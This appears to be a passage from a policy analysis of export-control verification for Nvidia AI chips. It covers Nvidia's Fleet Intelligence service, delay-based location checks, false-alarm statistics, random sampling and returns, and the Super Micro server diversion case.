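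BIS would also need a rule for reading the results. The integrity check has six possible values, including "Degraded", "Pending" and "Unsupported", and Nvidia's sample record is marked "Verified" even though the attestation result inside it is false. The sample is obviously made up (it places Baltimore about 27 km south of the real city), so it isn't evidence of a fault. But an auditor who read only the summary field of such a record would miss the failed attestation.

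The service can still catch some diversion. It could detect within a day a rack stolen from an honest firm, or one that a careless reseller switches on in Shanghai without removing the agent. Making the tool compulsory also changes the incentives for neoclouds, because they will have to explain any chips that they never enroll or that vanish. The requirement does less about a buyer that isn't a neocloud, or a shell company that never meant to run the chips itself. Gigabyte's customer in Malaysia could have been any of these.

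### What Nvidia learns about the site

The disclosure standard is easier to apply because Nvidia lists the data fields. For the claim that a chip is "outside China", BIS needs only the chip's identity, the date and a yes or no. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* describes a much longer record for each server.

| What Nvidia's service holds | What it reveals | What a coarse claim needs |
|---|---|---|
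| City, latitude and longitude | Possibly the district or the building | A yes or a no |
| Public and private network addresses | Where the firm joins the internet, and part of its internal layout | An address at which to reach the chip |
| GPU and chassis serial numbers | Which chips the firm has, how many, and which share a machine | The chip's identity |
| Firmware versions and attestation result | Whether the chip is genuine and up to date | A pass or a fail |
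| Power use, temperature and workload | How busy the firm is, hour by hour | Nothing |

The coordinates could be much less accurate than they look. Nvidia's sample gives them to four decimal places, or about ten meters, but an estimate based on timing could be off by a hundred kilometers. Even so, an approximate position, a public IP address and a GPU count would often be enough to identify the building, especially with a year of records.

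Nvidia usually has some record of who bought its chips, and it says it will keep inspecting customers' premises after shipment. If Nvidia has already visited a firm, it knows the address, and Fleet Intelligence adds a continuous record of how many chips the firm runs and how heavily it uses them. For most operators, that record is probably more valuable information than the address, and a location check doesn't need it.

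A customer can invite its cloud provider or another organization to view its records, according to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*. Access always covers the customer's whole organization, so the Malaysian firm apparently couldn't use this feature to show an auditor only one building's location.

Government access is less clear. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify their products for BIS audits, which suggests that the customer hands over the report. But Huang told the Senate that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government, and the company hasn't explained whether that includes Fleet Intelligence records. A US agency could also subpoena the records from Nvidia, whatever the customer had agreed to.

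Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change the period, according to its *Settings* page. A shorter period would leave less for a thief or a court to obtain, but would also remove evidence that BIS might want if it became suspicious six months later. Nvidia separately collects what it calls anonymous signals about faults across all its customers, and doesn't say how long it keeps them.

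### Nvidia's assurances and China's suspicion

Nvidia says its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", and that the agent can read data but can't change a GPU's settings. The open code makes the second claim fairly easy to check. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia therefore couldn't use the service to switch off GPUs it found in China, though the data might help it work out how they got there.

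These assurances are mostly about control. A program that can't alter anything can still report a firm's location and workload every few minutes. The denial of tracking hardware also doesn't rule out tracking by software, which is how Reuters said the feature works.

In July 2025, before Fleet Intelligence existed, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The agency cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, which reasonably describes the Chip Security Act. It also cited claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained such technology, and Nvidia denied that it did. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts think a chip's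 location can be verified without compromising its security.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't show that the Chinese agency was right about the H20. The service needs software that the owner installs, and at its general release it couldn't attest Hopper chips such as the H20. But Nvidia called the software optional in December 2025 and announced a requirement less than twelve months later, so customers in China, or in any country that worries about US surveillance, will find its next assurance harder to believe.

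Foreign customers have so far complained more about the new licensing rules than about the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He worried that the rules would slow business with properly vetted customers and end up "vilifying an entire region", but he was happy to adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped his customers get approval. This is one seller's view, given on the day of the announcement, and the data would come from his customers' servers. It still suggests that many firms would disclose far more than they need to if they couldn't get chips otherwise.

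### What would make it a coarse proof

The easiest change would be for Nvidia to add a version of the report that lists each chip's serial number, the date, a fixed region such as "outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau", and whether the chip was there. It would omit coordinates, addresses and workload, and would cover every chip registered to the firm or state which ones the operator had filtered out. This would limit what BIS learns, but Nvidia would still learn as much as it does now.

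Nvidia could limit what Fleet Intelligence reveals by separating the location check from the health monitoring. Nvidia's *Architecture* page describes sending data to a remote service as optional, so a location-only mode could leave the health data on the operator's own machines. The timing servers could seal each measured time in a signed commitment, give the operator the means to open it, and delete their own copy.

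Making the location check sound would take more work. Nvidia already sends its GPUs fresh challenges, but it would also need a landmark that times a quick reply from the GPU's protected hardware, with the signature sent afterward. Nvidia would then have to clear chips based only on upper bounds on their distance from landmarks, using a published time limit for each landmark.

Nvidia also shouldn't run all the landmarks, because it would be judging its own customers. BIS or an auditor could run a second landmark in the same city as Nvidia's and compare the results.

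Finally, Nvidia could pay an outside team to try to make a chip outside the permitted countries pass the location check, then publish the results along with how often honest customers' chips fail. It has the chips, the firmware engineers and more than 100,000 enrolled GPUs to measure. The GPU's quick reply is the one change that might not be possible on chips already sold, and only Nvidia knows whether a firmware update could add it.

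## Acting on the answers: failed checks, silent chips and inspections

A chip can pass a location check, fail it, or not answer. Most failures and silences will have innocent causes, so BIS would use up its staff's time investigating honest firms if it treated every one as smuggling. But if it ignored them all, it would have little reason to run the check.

### What each result justifies

A pass means someone used the chip's key near enough to a landmark to rule out the excluded region. The verifier can then leave that chip alone until its next check, unless a tip or a customs record gives another reason to doubt the chip's location.

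A failed check means only that no valid reply arrived within the time limit. Suppose a damaged cable forces traffic between chip 4417 in Johor and the Singapore landmark to go through Tokyo in both directions. The round trip would take more than 100 ms, far over the 13 ms limit, even though the chip hasn't moved.

The verifier should therefore repeat the check, then ask the firm what happened. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods* recommends investigating any suspicion and taking enforcement action only if the investigation confirms a violation. AI Frontiers similarly describes location checks as a way for BIS to focus its limited resources on suspicious activity.

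Repeated failures could still change what a seller has to do. Under BIS guidance, an exporter must inquire about a "red flag" in a transaction and can't escape that duty by avoiding the information. A run of unexplained failures would plausibly count as a red flag, so Nvidia couldn't safely ship the firm another thousand chips without asking about them.

A chip that doesn't reply is harder to interpret than one that replies slowly. It could be in a warehouse, in a building with no power, or in Shanghai with its network cable unplugged. A smuggler who expects a chip to fail the check has good reason to disconnect it from the landmarks, so diverted chips will probably go silent more often than they reply slowly.

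### A thousand false alarms a week

Suppose a verifier checks a million chips every week, and 0.1% of the chips in permitted places fail:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a week

If each alarm took an officer two hours, BIS would need about 50 full-time staff just to clear the false alarms. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but IAPS thinks even that would leave the agency short of resources.

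If 200 diverted chips also fail each week, only one alarm in six will be real. If the verifier retries every failed chip the next day, and innocent failures are independent, about one of the 1,000 honest chips will fail again, along with all 200 diverted chips. Nearly every remaining alarm will then be real.

In practice, innocent failures aren't independent, because a cable can take weeks to repair. If a tenth of these failures last that long, 100 honest chips will still be failing after the retry, and one alarm in three will be false. That rate is manageable, but many more retries over the next few days wouldn't lower it much.

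Retries don't make the check easier to cheat if the time limit is based on the fastest possible signal, because a chip in Shanghai can't respond within that limit however many attempts it gets. If the limit is based on typical speeds, each retry gives a smuggler with a fast private line another chance to pass.

Judging a whole cluster together helps with lasting faults. The five thousand chips in the Malaysian firm's building share an internet connection, so a rerouted cable would make them all fail at once. If that happened to one such building every five weeks, that alone would produce an average of 1,000 alarms a week, but BIS would need to make only one phone call per incident.

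Scattered failures need a different rule. At a rate of 0.1%, about five of the firm's chips would fail in an ordinary week. If failures are independent, more than 15 would fail in only about one week in 14,000. A verifier watching 200 clusters of this size could therefore set its alarm at 16 failures and expect less than one false alarm a year.

A thief who took ten chips could stay under that threshold, but the same ten chips would fail every week, so the verifier should also flag any chip that fails three weeks in a row. If 4,800 chips pass while 200 keep failing, the building's internet connection is probably fine, and the firm should explain where the 200 are.

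### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't answer a landmark until someone installs and connects it, and large stocks can stay in storage for a long time. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a personal newsletter, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to mainland China. If the verifier counted silence as failure, that stock alone would set off about 600,000 alarms a week.

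The verifier can't ignore silent chips, but landmarks only provide data on chips that reply. Without a list of every chip that should reply, the verifier wouldn't notice that a stolen one was silent. The central registry that IAPS recommends could supply that list.

The register should start with the list of public keys that the chipmaker creates at the factory. It should also record the firm responsible for each chip, the chip's permitted region, its current state and the date of its next check. A firm that resells a chip should remain responsible for it until someone updates the register, which gives every seller a reason to report the sale.

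| State of the chip | When silence becomes suspicious | Evidence the firm can offer |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | After the expected arrival date | The carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving record |
| In storage | After an agreed period | A random sample of chips, powered up and tested |
| Switched off or broken | When more chips fail than usual | The dead chips themselves |
| Running without an internet connection | After a missed audit | An on-site audit |

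BIS would have to build most of this register. According to IAPS, BIS's export records add up past shipments and don't show what a site holds now, and its general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs. One group of foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance must already keep such logs and report twice a year, so BIS could extend those duties to others. Tracking resales between third countries would also require help from foreign governments, and some may refuse.

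Companies have sometimes had employees follow the chips and account for every sealed crate to cover the shipping gap. Semiconductor Engineering calls this expensive and prone to abuse. It is cheaper to give each shipment an arrival date and check the chips as soon as someone turns them on.

A smuggler can easily claim that missing chips broke. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the Malaysian firm would lose about 22 of its 5,000 chips annually. If it reported 200 dead chips, BIS should ask to see them.

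Some honest sites can never answer a landmark because they keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act would let such sites use periodic on-site audits instead.

### Checking a sample

An inspector doesn't need to examine all five thousand chips. If a fraction f of a large fleet is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is:

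1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one missing chip. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 60 is also enough for a fleet of 100,000.

Detecting smaller thefts takes much larger samples. For the same 95% chance, the inspector has to check about 290 chips if 1% of the firm's chips are missing, and about 2,250 if only five are missing. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect that a firm has sold a large part of its fleet, but it is poor at finding a few stolen cards.

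The inspector must choose the 60 chips at random from the register and tell the firm which ones as late as possible. If the firm chooses them, or has a week to collect them, the calculation no longer applies. A chip should count as present only if it starts up and signs a fresh challenge, because a serial number on a sticker is easy to copy.

### The dummy servers

A US criminal case shows why the sticker isn't enough. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers with restricted AI chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Press reports identify the servers' manufacturer as Super Micro, which one of the defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded.

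The indictment alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm repackaged many of them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks of spring 2025.

When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas, including some at a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. They later reused some of these for a Commerce Department inspection, and one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. IAPS adds that, according to the indictment, a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

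One of the three, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that his four counts included conspiracy to obstruct justice. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

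Timing alone might not have exposed the dummies quickly, because servers stored in a warehouse can be offline for legitimate reasons. But an inspector who powered up 60 of them at random and sent each GPU a challenge would have received no valid replies from the replicas. IAPS recommends testing whether equipment works, looking for tampered labels and checking visitors' credentials against a list supplied beforehand. It mentions cryptographic attestation as a stronger but slower check than reading serial numbers. After this case, attestation should be the normal test for any chip in the sample.

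### What CSET's cost model found

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the model combined each method's cost with the number of diverted chips it was expected to detect.

Whether inspections cost less than landmarks depends on the number of sites. As a rough calculation, suppose that an inspection costs $10,000 and a million chips are spread evenly across 200 sites. Visiting every site once a year would cost $2 million, less than the $2.5 million to $12.5 million that IAPS estimates for running landmarks for a year. If the same chips were spread across 20,000 sites, the visits would cost $200 million, while the cost of the landmarks might hardly change. Timing checks would also cover every connected chip each week, whereas inspectors might check 60 chips per site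 each year.

The comparison also depends on how often each method catches a diverted chip. Nobody has published that rate for timing against a smuggler who is trying to cheat. Feldgoise considers inspections a useful supplement to timing, especially for following up on suspicious results. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use either method.

Detecting a chip in Shanghai through timing also does not recover it. Feldgoise describes the goal of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. That is another reason to investigate a cluster of 200 missing chips before 200 unrelated failures.

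### Returned chips and video

IAPS compares six ways to check where chips are. The first three columns below summarize its assessment, and the last lists what each method would probably reveal about the site.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Forged papers | Often a delivery address |
| On-site inspection | High | Staged equipment, high cost | The address, layout and equipment |
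| Fixed cameras | Medium | Synthetic video | The server rooms, and the site if the video carries coordinates |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Synthetic video | The outside of the building as well as the server rooms |
| Random return of chips | High | Swapped labels and replicas | That the chip was within a short shipping time |
| Timing | High | Relays, hacked landmarks, chips that are offline | A disc around a landmark |

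For a random return, BIS would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check them and send them back. BIS could lend the owner replacement chips in the meantime.

This alternative is the most promising for a firm that wants to keep its site private, because the chip travels to the inspector. The courier would know the pickup address, but the embassy wouldn't need it. The deadline is the weak point. A flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours, so a smuggler might get a single card back in time. Bringing 60 back through customs would be much harder.

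Unlike IAPS, CSET considers mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. This objection is strong if the embassy only reads labels, but much weaker if the embassy powers up each chip and has it sign a challenge, though that would require suitable equipment and trained staff.

IAPS also says returns would add only a small fraction to the chips that data centers already swap out, but this is true only for small samples. The Malaysian firm would ordinarily replace about 22 chips a year, so returning 60 would nearly quadruple the number it handles. Returning ten would be easier but would have only a 40% chance of revealing that 5% of the fleet was missing. Returns are also harder with newer systems, because removing one GPU from a 72-chip rack means taking out a tray of four.

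Inspecting by video avoids a site visit, but auditors need safeguards against AI-generated footage. An auditor can ask staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can film one another and digitally sign their footage, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses tamper-evident cameras to monitor nuclear material. Even a convincing video tour shows only what is in the building, not where the building is.

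In Iraq, the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons program. It then began to consider much broader information about each country. A chip inspector who visits only the sites a firm declares could make the same mistake. The register helps because it also lists the chips that should be somewhere else.

### Revealing the site in stages

An on-site inspection reveals where the site is, and the usual paperwork creates a permanent record of the location. Under the procedure IAPS proposes, the firm would provide a floor plan or rack map beforehand, and the inspectors would upload photographs tagged with the time and coordinates to a BIS database. The inspectors could leave out the coordinates, but they would still know the address.

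The verifier can delay that disclosure until less revealing checks have failed. IAPS suggests using timing continuously, video for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports or suspicious results. One possible schedule for the Malaysian firm would be:

| What has happened | Response | Who learns more about the site |
|---|---|---|
| One fail or missed reply | Retry automatically for three days | Nobody, if the same landmark does it |
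| No pass after three days | Pause new shipments and ask for an explanation | BIS learns about the fault |
| No good explanation after another week | Request a random return of chips | The courier |
| Missing or false chips, or no pass after a month | Send an independent auditor | The auditor learns the address |
| The auditor can't account for the chips | BIS inspects | BIS learns the address |

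The firm should give BIS a sealed commitment to the chips' address when it first installs them, and a new one whenever it moves them. If the auditor later has to visit, the firm opens the commitment to the auditor alone. This stops the firm from naming a different building after the alarm. The firm could still commit to a false address, but the auditor would then find no chips there and report that to BIS.

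A schedule like this gives a smuggler up to a month before anyone visits. Pausing shipments limits the damage, which matters when $510 million worth of servers can disappear in three weeks. BIS should also be able to skip stages when it has strong evidence, such as a reply from a Shanghai address.

The verifier could also abuse the schedule by having a landmark falsely report slow replies, which could force an honest firm to reveal its site. The parties should fix the time limits in advance and let a second landmark under separate control confirm a failure. If the firm receives the measurements along with the sealed times, it can also challenge a result that doesn't match its own network records.

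### Who bears the burden

Honest firms would answer nearly all the checks. Before any retries, they would also answer nearly all the questions about failures. They would pay for the firmware updates, the returned chips and the staff who deal with auditors, while a smuggler could unplug its machines. Hoefer argues that useful tracking would require vast infrastructure, intensive verification and reliable international cooperation, and that this level of control doesn't exist.

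The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act doesn't mandate a specific technology, and that companies, rather than the government, would prove where their chips are. That is a fair answer about flexibility, but the work still has to be done, and letting companies supply the proof leaves most of it with them.

A better reply is that honest firms already suffer for other people's smuggling, through the November licensing rule and Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments. If officials treated a firm's license application more favorably because of a weekly check, the firm would probably welcome the check, even with an occasional false alarm. But nobody has promised that, and without such a promise, the critics are right that honest firms would do extra work for little in return.

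The burden would also fall more heavily on small companies. A company with 50 chips and one internet line will fail checks more often than one with a backup connection, and it needs someone to answer BIS's questions just as a company with 5,000 chips does. BIS could give small companies longer to reply, or let them return a few chips each year instead of doing weekly timing checks.
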